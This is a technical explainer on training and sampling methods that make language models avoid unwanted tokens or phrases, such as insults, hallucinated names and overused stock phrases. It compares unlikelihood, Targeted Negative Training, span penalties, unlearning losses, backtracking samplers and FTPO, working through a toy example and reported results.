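The penalties affect the middle word, "of", most because it was certain to follow "piece". The 60 penalties change the probability of "piece" little, because 900 other sentences already use different words in its place. No other word follows "piece", so the probability of "of" depends only on the balance between 60 penalties and 40 acceptable uses. The probability it loses goes to words that appear in none of the sentences. At either weight, the chatbot would write "This phone is a piece" and then something arbitrary in about 2.4 per cent of its sentences.

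The penalty also makes the acceptable phrases rarer. "Piece of art" and "piece of history" together make up 4 per cent of the old chatbot's sentences and 4.3 per cent after the exact correction. With the penalty, their share falls to 1.6 per cent at a weight of 1 and 0.16 per cent at a weight of 10. In this calculation, a larger weight therefore doesn't help the shop, since "crap" is already at zero, and it removes nearly all of the harmless phrases.

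The acceptable phrases also keep "piece" from disappearing. If the training set has none, the best probability for "piece" is zero. That would be correct for a chatbot that always follows "piece of" with "crap", but it would be a mistake if the shop had collected a few thousand insults and left out the harmless sentences that begin the same way.

If the reviewer marked "piece" and "crap" but left "of" alone, the probabilities would be 0.04, 1 and 0, which is almost exactly correct. If the reviewer marked only "crap", "piece" would stay at 0.10, as it does when the shop masks only "crap". So in this example, penalising "piece" helps but penalising "of" does harm.

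The calculation assumes that the model fits these sentences perfectly and learns about "of" from nothing else. A real model has already been trained on many uses of "piece of cake" and "piece of paper" when the shop retrains it, which may slow the fall. The shop could protect "of" by adding sentences containing these phrases to the training set, if it knew in advance which words needed protection.

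### Targeted Negative Training

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi designed Targeted Negative Training in 2024 to give the model a complete target at every position, including the marked ones. It has five steps:

1. Let the original model write a reply to each prompt.
2. Mark the unwanted tokens in the replies.
3. Run a copy of the original model over each reply and record the probability it gives to every possible next token at every position.
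4. At each marked position, set the marked token's probability to zero and renormalise. At all other positions, keep the original probabilities.
5. Train the model to match the resulting probabilities.

The third step takes little computation because a language model computes all its next-token probabilities in a single pass over the text. This method uses the whole distribution at each position, whereas ordinary training on a reply uses only the token that appears there. The developer has to keep the original model in memory and run it at every training step, but the finished model is as fast as before.

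The method also trains on the text after a marked token. In early trials, the researchers found that this helped the model stay close to its original behaviour, although in theory it is unnecessary because the corrected model should never reach that text.

If the reviewer marks all three words of the insult, the target for "piece" after "This phone is a" is zero. With unlikelihood, acceptable sentences that also continue with "piece" keep its probability above zero. They don't do so here, at least if the shop applies each mark to every text with the same prefix.

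If the shop applies a mark only to the text in which the reviewer made it, the targets conflict. Suppose the reviewer marks only "crap". In the 60 insults, the target probability of "crap" after "piece of" is 0. In the 40 sentences that go on to "art" or "history", nothing is marked, so the target for "crap" is still 0.6. The result of training depends on how it measures distance from the target. With the forward KL divergence, KL(target‖new model), the best compromise is the average of the targets, so "crap" keeps a probability of 0.24.

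With the reverse divergence, KL(new model‖target), the probability of "crap" would fall to about 0.0003. This divergence penalises the model much more heavily for giving probability to a token whose target is near zero. It would be infinite if the target were exactly zero, so Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi first add 0.000001 to every target probability. Their training data had one reply per prompt, so exact conflicts like this should have been rare, but similar prompts could still give the model conflicting targets. This may partly explain why the fully forward version changed their model least but could not reduce unwanted text beyond a certain level.

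### How well did it work?

The main tests used T5-base, with 220 million parameters, to write news summaries and replies to online comments. For each method, the researchers tried weights from 0.0001 to 10,000 on the marked tokens. At every weight, the models trained with negative likelihood or unlikelihood scored at most 40 BLEU for similarity to the original replies and 54 for similarity to the original summaries. Most versions of the new method could keep more of the original text if the developer accepted a smaller cut in unwanted text.

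The table compares replies at settings that cut toxicity by at least 75 per cent. The unmarked tokens get the ordinary loss in every row except the last two.

| Training | Similarity to old replies (BLEU) | Identical replies (%) | Replies with toxic spans (%) | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 8.2 | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 14 | 2 | 1.8 | 287 | 136 |
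| Unlikelihood | 37 | 20 | 1.7 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted, marked tokens only (reverse KL) | 39 | 23 | 1.9 | 23 | 1 |
| Targeted, all tokens (forward KL) | 61 | 40 | 1.9 | 33 | 3 |
| Targeted, all tokens (reverse KL for marked tokens, forward KL for others) | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 21 | 3 |

With unlikelihood, about one reply in twenty contained stray question marks. The method in the fourth row differs from unlikelihood only in how it treats the marked tokens. It almost eliminates the question marks but hardly changes similarity. So giving the model a target at the marked positions prevents nonsense there. The large gain in similarity comes from holding the unmarked positions to their original probabilities. Doing this might also improve unlikelihood, but the researchers did not test the combination.

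The toxicity figures leave out any insult the tagger fails to recognise, but the similarity scores and question mark counts don't depend on the tagger in this way.

The gain was smaller for hallucinations, the names in summaries that the labelling program could not find in the article. When their rate had to fall by at least 75 per cent, unlikelihood lowered it from 21.3 to 3.4 per cent, with a similarity of 50. The only version of Targeted Negative Training listed at that level, which uses the ordinary loss on unmarked tokens, lowered it to 3.7 per cent, with a similarity of 49. Its summaries were more fluent, with 67 stray "??" against 324 for unlikelihood. Negative likelihood produced summaries with 1,297 repeated words, up from 76 in the originals.

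Over the whole range of reductions in hallucinations, the new methods together still kept more of the original summaries than the two penalties did. The area under the curve of similarity against reduction in hallucinations was 55.5 for the new methods and 44.6 for the two penalties. For toxicity the difference was much larger, 73.9 against 32.9.

Only the hallucination test was repeated on a larger model, the 1-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2. For cuts in hallucination of up to 50 per cent, Targeted Negative Training kept the summaries more similar to the originals than negative likelihood and unlikelihood did. Larger cuts were hard to achieve with it. The other two methods achieved them but produced many more visible errors. Since these results come from small models and date from 2024, they don't show how the methods would compare on a current model.

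Training on comments that people had written and labelled, instead of on the model's own replies, lowered the area for toxicity from 73.9 to 41.9 for the new methods and from 32.9 to 7.4 for the penalties. A model is likely to reach the prefixes in its own text again, but it may rarely write the ones in other people's comments, and correcting it after those prefixes changes the model for little benefit.

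### When an unmarked word takes over

Removing one word makes its alternatives more common, and some may be insults too. Suppose the chatbot writes "junk" in the tenth of cases where it would have followed "piece of" with "history", and the reviewer marks "crap" but not "junk". Once training has set the probability of "crap" to zero and renormalised the rest, the probability of "junk" after "piece of" rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Rude sentences still fall overall, from 7 to 2.5 per cent.

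In one published example, the original model writes that it is not a "troll". One version of Targeted Negative Training replaces that word with "joker" and another with "'oldgit'". "Oldgit" comes from a username quoted in the comment the model is replying to, and it contains "git", a mild British insult, so a reviewer might not count it as an improvement.

Unlikelihood training can have the same effect, perhaps more strongly, because it raises the most likely alternatives the most. A close synonym will often be one of these, since it fits the same contexts as the marked word.

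The shop can mark "junk" in the new model's text and train again. With Targeted Negative Training, removing "crap" and "junk" one after the other, in either order, gives the same target distribution as removing both at once, because each step only deletes a word and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi therefore suggest repeating the method as new unwanted words turn up. This works only if someone reads the new output or runs a marker that recognises the substitutes.

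### Does it matter which tokens get the penalty?

There seems to be no published experiment that keeps the unwanted phrases the same and changes only which of their tokens are penalised. Such an experiment would show whether the penalty harms the model's use of "of" as the calculation predicts. The closest evidence comes from experiments that vary which tokens are marked across a whole text or answer.

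Welleck and colleagues made one such comparison in 2019. Penalising a random tenth of the tokens their model wrote cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 43 to 25 per cent, while penalising the repeated sequences cut it to 13 per cent. Penalising a random 90 per cent of the tokens left repetition unchanged and halved the number of different words the model used. So penalising the wrong tokens can still help, but only if few of them are penalised. Repetition may be unusually easy to reduce this way, because almost any change to a repetitive text makes it less repetitive.

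More recent experiments concern unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular facts. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) used a benchmark of questions about invented authors and a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. When an answer names an author's genre, the model needs to forget only the genre, because the rest is ordinary English. The researchers compared penalising every token with penalising only the tokens that carry the facts, which they identified using existing labels.

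Their main loss is p^β × log p, which they call saturated. It is negative likelihood multiplied by a power of the token's probability, and it stops pushing the probability down at e^(−1/β), or 0.7 per cent if β is 0.2. A language model judged the answers. The scores are percentages, and the last column is the forgetting minus the damage to other knowledge:

| Loss | Tokens penalised | Facts forgotten | Other knowledge lost | Difference |
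|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | all | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Saturated | only those with the facts | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| Negative likelihood | only those with the facts | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |

With the same loss, better marks more than doubled the overall score. But negative likelihood with perfect marks scored two points lower than the saturated loss with no marks. Each result comes from a single run, so that difference may be chance, but the other gaps are much larger. The result for negative likelihood fits the analysis of the two penalties, in which negative likelihood pushes hardest on tokens that are already rare.

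Accurate marking also doesn't protect the unmarked words by itself. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to pick out the unwanted words in answers from the same benchmark, and applied a penalty derived from DPO to only those words. The model's score on other tasks still fell by 74 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent when they penalised whole answers, and it became worse at predicting the unmarked words. Adding an ordinary loss on those words slowed the decline considerably. In the shop's example, the acceptable uses of "piece" serve the same purpose.

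*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) chooses which tokens to penalise without using labels. It hides the nouns in a question and measures how much this changes the probability of each token in the answer. It combines this measure with entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and penalises only the tokens that score highest. The paper reports better forgetting with less damage than penalising whole answers. However, selecting tokens this way also changes the total size of the penalty, so the improvement may not come only from a better choice of tokens.

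Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight tokens by entropy alone and keep the sum of the weights fixed for each answer. The more uncertain the model is about the next token, the larger that token's share of the penalty. Applied to the insult, this rule would spare "of", since the chatbot has no uncertainty after "piece", and would still penalise "piece" and "crap". Marking those two words came closest to the exact correction in the calculation above.

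Nobody seems to have tried the rule on unwanted phrases, where it has an obvious weakness. If the chatbot always followed "piece of" with "crap", the entropy at that position would also be zero, and the insult itself would go unpenalised.

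## Can training find the tokens to blame within a marked span?

A reviewer who highlights "piece of crap" usually doesn't say which of the three words is the problem. A separate penalty on each word makes the model less likely to produce "of" as well as "crap". In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed Training with Annotations, a method for machine translation that applies a single penalty to the highlighted phrase as a whole. They designed it to learn which tokens to penalise within a span.

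### One penalty for the whole span

Let P be the probability that the model writes the complete marked span, given the text before it. This is the product of the probabilities p of the span's tokens. The loss for the span is

loss = −w × log(1 − P)

This is the unlikelihood loss with a span in place of a single token. The weight w depends on the severity the translators assigned to the error under MQM, their grading scheme. Text before the first error gets the ordinary loss, and acceptable text after an error gets no loss.

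To make P small, it is enough for one token in the span to become improbable. The push on each token's score, or logit, shows which token training will choose. If a token's score rises by a small amount ε, its probability rises by p(1 − p)ε. The other probabilities in the product stay the same, so P rises by P(1 − p)ε. The loss rises by 1/(1 − P) for each unit of P. Multiplying these and leaving out the weight gives

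push on a token's own score = P / (1 − P) × (1 − p)

For a span of one token, P equals p and the push is p, as in ordinary unlikelihood training. In a longer span, P / (1 − P) is the same for every token, so the pushes differ only by the factor 1 − p. The span penalty therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, which is the reverse of what separate penalties do.

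This helps with the mistranslation "a blessing in disguise", where "guise" isn't to blame because hardly anything else can follow "dis". Suppose "dis" has probability 0.2 and "guise" 0.98. Separate penalties would then push "guise" about five times as hard as "dis", but the span penalty would barely push it. The table also includes the shop's insult and "a story about", the other marked phrase from that translation, with invented probabilities. All the pushes are calculated from the formulas above.

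| Marked token | Probability | Push from separate penalties | Push from the span penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dis" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.195 |
| "guise" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| "a" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| "story" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| "about" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| "piece" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| "of" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "crap" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.026 |

In "a story about", the word to blame is "story". Of the three words, separate penalties push "story" the least and the span penalty pushes it the most, although the span penalty still pushes "a" about half as hard as "story".

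### Why "piece" gets more blame than "crap"

The span penalty spares "of", but it pushes "piece" down about twice as hard as "crap". A shop that wants to keep "piece of art" needs the opposite. An improbable token may just be an unusual but harmless choice by the model.

The order makes some sense, because the span penalty pushes hardest on the token that raises the risk of a violation by the largest factor. If the insult is the only unwanted continuation, a token's probability p equals the violation probability before the token divided by the violation probability after it. "Piece" therefore multiplies the risk by ten, and "crap" by only 1.7. The exact correction also lowers the probability of "piece", but only to 0.043.

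On its own, the span penalty would lower "piece" much further. Suppose training changes only the scores of the three marked words, in very small steps, and stops when the insult is a tenth as common as before. "Piece" then falls from 0.10 to 0.017, while "crap" falls only from 0.6 to 0.35. "Piece of art" and "piece of history" together drop from 4 to 1.1 per cent of sentences.

The result is much better if the training set also contains acceptable sentences. In the same 1,000 sentences as before, 40 contain an acceptable "piece of". The total loss is lowest when "piece" has probability 0.043, "of" has 1 and "crap" has 0. From "piece" onwards, these probabilities match those of the exact correction. With separate penalties, "of" ended up at 0.4.

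The span penalty disappears as soon as any one of the three words reaches zero probability. Once "crap" is gone, P is zero, and only the acceptable sentences determine the probabilities of "piece" and "of", whatever the weight w. With separate penalties, "of" continues to lose probability even after the model has stopped writing "crap".

If no acceptable sentence in the training set contains "piece of", the loss is lowest when the probability of "piece" is zero, just as with separate penalties. Training with the span penalty therefore can't identify "piece" as harmless from the insults alone. A short training run could also stop while the probability of "piece" is still too low, since early updates tend to reduce it.

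### Longer marks and weaker penalties

The span penalty also depends on where the reviewer starts the mark. If the mark is "a piece of crap" and "a" has probability 0.5, P halves to 0.03, and the pushes on "piece" and "crap" also fall by about half. Separate penalties would push those two words as hard as before but add a push of 0.5 on "a".

The effect is much larger for long spans. In a span of five tokens, each with probability 0.5, P is 1/32. The span penalty pushes each token with a strength of 0.016, compared with 0.5 from separate penalties. This is partly reasonable, because the model would rarely write exactly those five tokens. But it might often make the same mistake in other words, and penalizing one wording does little to prevent that.

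We can't expect reviewers to agree on boundaries this precisely. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four people mark what they liked and disliked in a model's answers. On 100 items that all four marked, agreement on the exact spans was negligible. The researchers point out that the annotators may not have disagreed, since nobody had asked them to mark every fault and each might have accepted the others' marks. Even so, two reasonable marks for the same fault could lead to quite different span penalties.

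### The translation experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on translation models with 602 million parameters, using the English-German and Chinese-English translations that professional translators had marked. They compared it with several other ways of using the same data, including ordinary training on only the better translations, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse translations.

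Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2025) report that Training with Annotations did better than these baselines on two automatic metrics of translation quality. The gains were clear for English-to-German translation but smaller for Chinese-to-English, where some were not statistically significant.

These two baselines use only verdicts on whole translations. Beating them is good evidence that the marks contain useful information, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from multiplying the token probabilities together. A comparison with separate penalties on the same spans would test that more directly. Looking at "dis" and "guise" themselves would also be useful, since a score for a whole translation doesn't show which token the model learned to avoid.

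The data suit the method fairly well. Translators marked only four or five tokens in an average translation, so most spans must be short enough that P is not negligible. Each source text also had about ten translations, so a correct word in a marked span is more likely to appear unmarked in another translation. A dataset containing only a few thousand insults would have neither advantage.

### What to do with the text after an error

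Acceptable text that follows an error, such as "and I want a refund" after the insult, consists of off-trajectory tokens. One argument for ignoring these tokens is that a corrected model should never reach them. They may also be fluent only because of the error.

Ignoring the text after an error can waste a lot of data. Suppose a translation has 40 tokens and its only error covers tokens 10 to 13. The model gets ordinary training on the first nine tokens, one penalty for the error, and nothing from the last 27. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, leaving these tokens out still produced a large gain in one language pair and made no difference in the other.

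Targeted Negative Training keeps them, although Lily Zhang is the first author of both papers. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi found that keeping them helped the model stay close to its original behaviour.

The two results may be compatible, because training on the later tokens has a different effect in each method. In Targeted Negative Training, the original model wrote the text, and the target at every unmarked position is that model's own probabilities. Training on "and I want a refund" therefore only trains the model to keep its original predictions there. The marked translations came from other systems, so the ordinary loss would train the model to copy how another system continued after a mistake, which is of little use to a developer who wants better translations. Settling the question would require trying both kinds of target on the same texts.

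A third answer comes from work on mathematical reasoning. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, which uses a second model to find the first wrong step in a failed solution, then rewards everything before that step and penalises everything from there on. This seems sensible for a calculation, where later steps usually build on the mistake, but for the chatbot it would mean penalising the polite request for a refund. *Know When to Stop* also notes that a single cut at the first error fits badly when the answer changes several times within a solution.

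### Marked spans in later work

The later methods for marked spans don't settle whether a penalty on the whole span is better, because they mostly return to giving each token a separate signal. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) trains translation models by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the error spans that a program called xCOMET finds. It assumes that all words in a span are equally serious errors, so "dis" and "guise" would get the same negative reward. Translation quality improved in experiments with English, German and French, so the method can work without identifying which word in the span is wrong.

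Huang, Yan and colleagues tested separate penalties on newer and larger models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025). They had four models write about 112,000 summaries and asked GPT-4o to mark any span that contradicted the source or wasn't in it. It marked at least one span in about 48,000 of them. The models then got ordinary training on the clean summaries and a penalty for each marked token in the rest. They weren't trained on the unmarked tokens of a faulty summary, even those that came before the first error.

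One of their examples is a chat in which Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on clean summaries wrote that Robert had agreed to help "by providing the address of the store". The wrong word is "providing", and a correct summary might well need "address". After unlikelihood training, the model still used "address", writing that Robert had "requested the store's address".

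On a test set of such chats, the largest model scored 4.58 out of 5 for factual consistency when trained only on clean summaries, 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.64 with negative likelihood. Negative likelihood worked only with a very small weight on the marked tokens, and larger weights could leave the model unable to write coherent text. GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave these scores, so the model may partly have learned GPT-4o's particular judgements. AlignScore, a separate measure, also rose for all four models with either penalty.

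Huang and colleagues did not test a penalty on P, and their marks would have been a hard case for it. GPT-4o marked an average of 23 to 43 per cent of the tokens in the faulty chat summaries, depending on which model wrote the summaries. That is at least twice the average share that translators marked in the German translations, though the translators' average includes translations without errors. If the marked tokens formed long spans, P would often have been close to zero.

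*BALTO* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to reduce false statements, warns that a model trained only with penalties on tokens may write shorter or less informative answers. Rewarding every correct fact could instead lead to padding. *BALTO* therefore gives negative feedback to false factual tokens and positive feedback to true ones, and balances the total within each answer.

### Sparing innocent tokens in other ways

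A method can spare a forced token without using the span's probability. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the push that reinforcement learning gives to each token of a wrong answer. With a reward of −1, the push is p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so it is small for tokens that are very unlikely or nearly certain. For "piece", "of" and "crap" the values are 0.09, 0 and 0.24. This spares "of" and puts most of the blame on "crap", which suits the shop better than the span penalty does. But for "a story about" the values are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.09, so "story" gets the least blame. Each rule works for only one of the two phrases, because neither has any information about what the words mean.

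*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) adds such information by comparing two sets of probabilities. It penalises a token only if the token is more probable under a negative condition, meant to bring out flaws, than in a reference model. The penalty grows with the difference. "Guise" would probably not be penalised, since it is almost certain after "dis" in either case. "Crap" would be, if the negative condition made the chatbot ruder. "Piece" might be penalised too, because a ruder chatbot would also start the insult more often. The method further weakens the push on high-probability tokens, and another term in its loss keeps the model near the reference.

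Another way to protect "piece" is to compare the wrong answer with good ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) estimates how much a penalty on each token of a wrong answer would lower the probability of correct answers to the same question. It does this by comparing the model's internal activations for the wrong and correct answers. If the estimated harm is above a threshold, the method reduces the penalty on that token. In the shop's case, this could protect "piece" if the chatbot had also written "This phone is a piece of art" in reply to the same prompt. Like the span penalty, this method needs acceptable examples.

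In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict whether each token in an existing answer is correct, without using penalties. The idea is that learning to recognise bad tokens will also make the model write fewer of them. They report more faithful summaries on 11 datasets that differ from the training data, and the method also worked for translation. Versions that judged whole texts didn't bring similar benefits. But the model still learns from the token labels it gets, so if "guise" is labelled "wrong", it learns that "guise" is wrong.

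Another option is to replace the marked span instead of penalising it. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its own answers one disliked span at a time, changing words outside the span when necessary. Each version and the next formed a preference pair. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 marked answers, and people preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary pairs of separate answers. Most of the benefit came from the rewriting, since using every intermediate version was only slightly better than pairing the original answer with the final one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

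Unlike the mark, the rewrite shows where an acceptable text first departs from the unwanted one. If the rewrite changes "piece of crap" to "piece of engineering", the two texts first differ at "crap".

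## What happens when training targets only the first token of a phrase?

A reviewer who can't decide which word of "piece of crap" is to blame could mark only the first one. One method trains against the first token alone and gets good results, even though "piece" also begins harmless phrases like "piece of art". It developed from a way of banning phrases while a model writes, which involves no training.

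### Three ways to ban a phrase

The simplest ban blocks a phrase's first token everywhere, which also blocks every harmless phrase that starts with it. A narrower ban blocks the last token only when the rest of the phrase comes just before it. The *logits process* code in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, does this by comparing the latest tokens with the beginning of a banned phrase at each step. If they match, it sets the score of the phrase's final token to the lowest possible value. The model can then still write "piece of art" when another phrase starting with "piece of" is banned, but it can also get partway through a banned phrase and be unable to finish it, as when it has written "cat" and can't add "atonic".

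A backtracking sampler waits until the full phrase has appeared, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability at that position and draws again. With the invented numbers used so far, it would backtrack only in the 6 per cent of sentences that contain the insult. If it rules out "piece" in those sentences, the share of all sentences that continue with another word rises from 0.90 to 0.96, while "piece of art" stays at 0.03 and "piece of history" at 0.01. By this calculation, the KL divergence from the old chatbot is 0.0620, compared with 0.0619 for the exact correction and 0.105 for blocking "piece" every time.

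Blocking the first token does very little damage if it happens only after the phrase has appeared. This takes extra computing time, because the model has to write part of the text again.

### Playing Taboo with a language model

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, compared a fixed ban with backtracking. They used the game Taboo, in which a player must get others to guess a word without saying certain forbidden words. They transcribed 194 Italian cards and gave them to two open models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and gpt-oss (20 billion).

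For the fixed ban, a program took the stems of a card's forbidden words and blocked every token that could begin one of these stems or that itself began with one. This removed 469 tokens per card on average, out of 262,145. The card for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, forbids the phrase "per la miseria". "Per" and "la" are very common Italian words, so the program blocked 2,171 tokens on this card, including prepositions, articles and "larghezza" (width).

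The backtracking version checked each word only after it was complete. If the word was forbidden, it went back to the word's first token and blocked that token in that one place. The table also includes models that only had the forbidden words in their prompt. "Guessed" means that the first token of the right answer was among Gemma's ten most likely next tokens when it was given the description.

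| Model | Measure (%) | Prompt only | Fixed ban | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | followed the rules | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| | guessed | 11.3 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| gpt-oss, no reasoning | followed the rules | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| | guessed | 18.6 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| gpt-oss, with reasoning | followed the rules | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |
| | guessed | 16.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |

Surprisingly, descriptions written under the fixed ban were about as easy to guess as those written with backtracking. The largest difference was one percentage point, or two cards. Nearly all the remaining violations under either ban came from descriptions that gave away the target word itself, which neither ban covered.

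The descriptions had at most 30 words, and a model can usually work around a few hundred missing tokens. Guessing is also a crude measure here, since Gemma got only 30 per cent of the words within ten guesses even when people wrote the descriptions. Some of the text was plainly bad. Under one of the bans, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

### Finding and blocking stock phrases

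A Taboo card has five forbidden entries, but a developer who wants to rid a model of its stock phrases may have thousands. Paech and colleagues designed Antislop for this purpose in October 2025. To find the phrases, they had each model write 2,000 texts from creative writing prompts and counted single words and combinations of two or three words, skipping function words. They then computed

ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

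For Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" had a ratio of about 85,500, and the combination "heart hammered ribs" had a ratio of about 1,190. To be listed, a pattern had to appear in responses to at least three different prompts, which excluded character names that appeared in only one story.

When a listed pattern appears, the Antislop sampler backtracks to the pattern's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), and draws again, where s is a strength setting between 0 and 1. It also ignores any token whose probability is too small compared with the most likely one. The sampler blocks every listed pattern at full strength, but at lower strengths a pattern can get through when the alternatives are too unlikely.

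Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. In the paper's example, "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 at one point and the runner-up, "Mural", has 0.0005. With the strength s at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "Mural", so the sampler allows the word. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90 per cent of the patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

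This backtracking slows generation. With 1,000 patterns on the list, the model produced 69 per cent less text per second, and with 8,000 it produced 96 per cent less. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few users would need such long lists.

### Final Token Preference Optimization

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the bans into the model to avoid the slowdown. Each time the sampler detects a banned pattern, it records a training example with three parts: the text up to the pattern, the pattern's first token as the rejected token, and several alternatives that were plausible at the same position. One example has the text "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

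In the shop's case, the text would be "This phone is a", the rejected token "piece", and the alternatives perhaps "disappointment", "letdown", "failure" and "waste". The rest of the phrase, "of crap", doesn't appear in the example. *Auto-Antislop*, Paech's guide to the software, adds that the program discards a case if no alternative is plausible enough. This keeps a model from being trained to replace a word that has no good substitute.

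The loss has three parts, all based on the tokens' raw scores. Write y_r for the rejected token's score, y_c for an alternative's score and Δ_c for the gap y_c − y_r. The first part rewards the model for ranking the alternatives above the rejected token:

preference part = Σ w_c × log(1 + e^(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

The sums run over the alternatives. The weight w_c shrinks to zero as the gap reaches the margin m, which is 2 by default, so an alternative that is far enough ahead no longer affects training.

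The second part keeps the scores of the rejected token and its alternatives near their old values. It ignores changes smaller than a tolerance τ:

target part = average of max(|y_j − old y_j| − τ, 0)²

The third part covers all the other tokens in the vocabulary and has no tolerance:

remaining part = average of (y_j − old y_j)²

The total is

loss = preference part + λ₁ × target part + λ₂ × remaining part

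In the settings for Gemma, λ₁ is 0.05 and λ₂ is 0.4, so the loss penalizes changes to the other tokens' scores more heavily than changes to the scores it is meant to move. Paech and colleagues compare scores rather than probabilities because probabilities have to add up to 1. When "Elara" becomes less likely, the probabilities of unrelated words change even if their scores don't, and a penalty on probabilities would push against those changes.

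FTPO doesn't try to reduce the rejected token's probability to zero. At a logit gap of 2, an alternative is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the rejected token. With four alternatives at that gap, "piece" could have a probability of at most 3.3 per cent. This is close to the exact correction's 4.3 per cent only by coincidence, because the loss doesn't account for how often "piece" leads to the insult and would set the same limit if it hardly ever did.

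### How well did it work?

The main experiment used Gemma-3-12B and lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. Paech and colleagues also trained the model with DPO for comparison. GPT-5 scored the quality of ordinary stories and Claude Sonnet 4 scored long ones. The diversity score measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model's score set at 100.

| Training | Patterns listed | Suppressed (%) | Story quality | Long stories | Diversity |
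|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The sampler at full strength suppressed every pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than the original model's. Banning first tokens everywhere was by far the worst option, scoring 28. FTPO came close to the sampler's quality and needs no backtracking after training. At 8,000 patterns, FTPO suppressed only slightly more than DPO, but DPO made the writing much worse.

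FTPO lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test by at most about one percentage point, while DPO lowered it by two to four. FTPO was less effective on Llama-3.3-70B, where it suppressed only 66 per cent of 1,000 patterns. That model became repetitive so easily that Paech and colleagues trained only its final layer.

All the quality scores come from language models, and Paech and colleagues say that human raters should repeat the evaluation. They also leave toxic text to future work, so nobody knows yet whether the method works as well on insults as it does on overused names such as Elara.

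### The loss made the difference

DPO and FTPO learned from the same examples, with the same first tokens rejected, so DPO's worse results can't come from how much text was marked. The table is therefore not evidence for marking single tokens. One difference between the methods is that DPO promotes a single alternative per example, while FTPO promotes several. DPO also keeps pushing the rejected token and its alternative apart without a stopping point.

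Changes to FTPO itself had even larger effects, although the rejected tokens were first tokens in every run. With the default settings and a longer training run, the model suppressed 84.5 per cent of the patterns and scored 67.9 for quality. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the margin, suppression rose to 98.2 per cent, but quality fell to 19.6 and the text degenerated into single repeated words. Without the target part of the loss, quality was 39.7. With a much stronger target part, the model wrote well but suppressed only 55.9 per cent of the patterns.

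DPO also has a setting that can keep the model closer to its old behaviour. With this set to a high value, DPO reduced quality by less than 1 per cent, but it suppressed 74.7 per cent of a list of 1,000 patterns, compared with 94.4 per cent for FTPO.

Testing how the choice of marked token affects training would mean keeping the loss fixed and rejecting the last token, or the whole phrase, instead of the first. Paech and colleagues didn't run this test, and their list would have made it a weak one. Half the entries in the configuration for 2,000 patterns are single words, and if a word is one token long, its first token is also its last.

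### Why rejecting the first token can work

A ban on "piece" applies everywhere, but FTPO rejects "piece" only after texts where the insult did follow. Those are more likely to be texts where it usually follows. Suppose "piece" appears equally often in complaints, where it leads to the insult 90 per cent of the time, and in product descriptions, where it does so 5 per cent of the time. For a ban, the average of 47.5 per cent applies, which is below the break-even of about 63 per cent for blocking the first token instead of the last. But about 95 per cent of FTPO's training examples come from complaints, where the insult follows 90 per cent of the time, well above the break-even.

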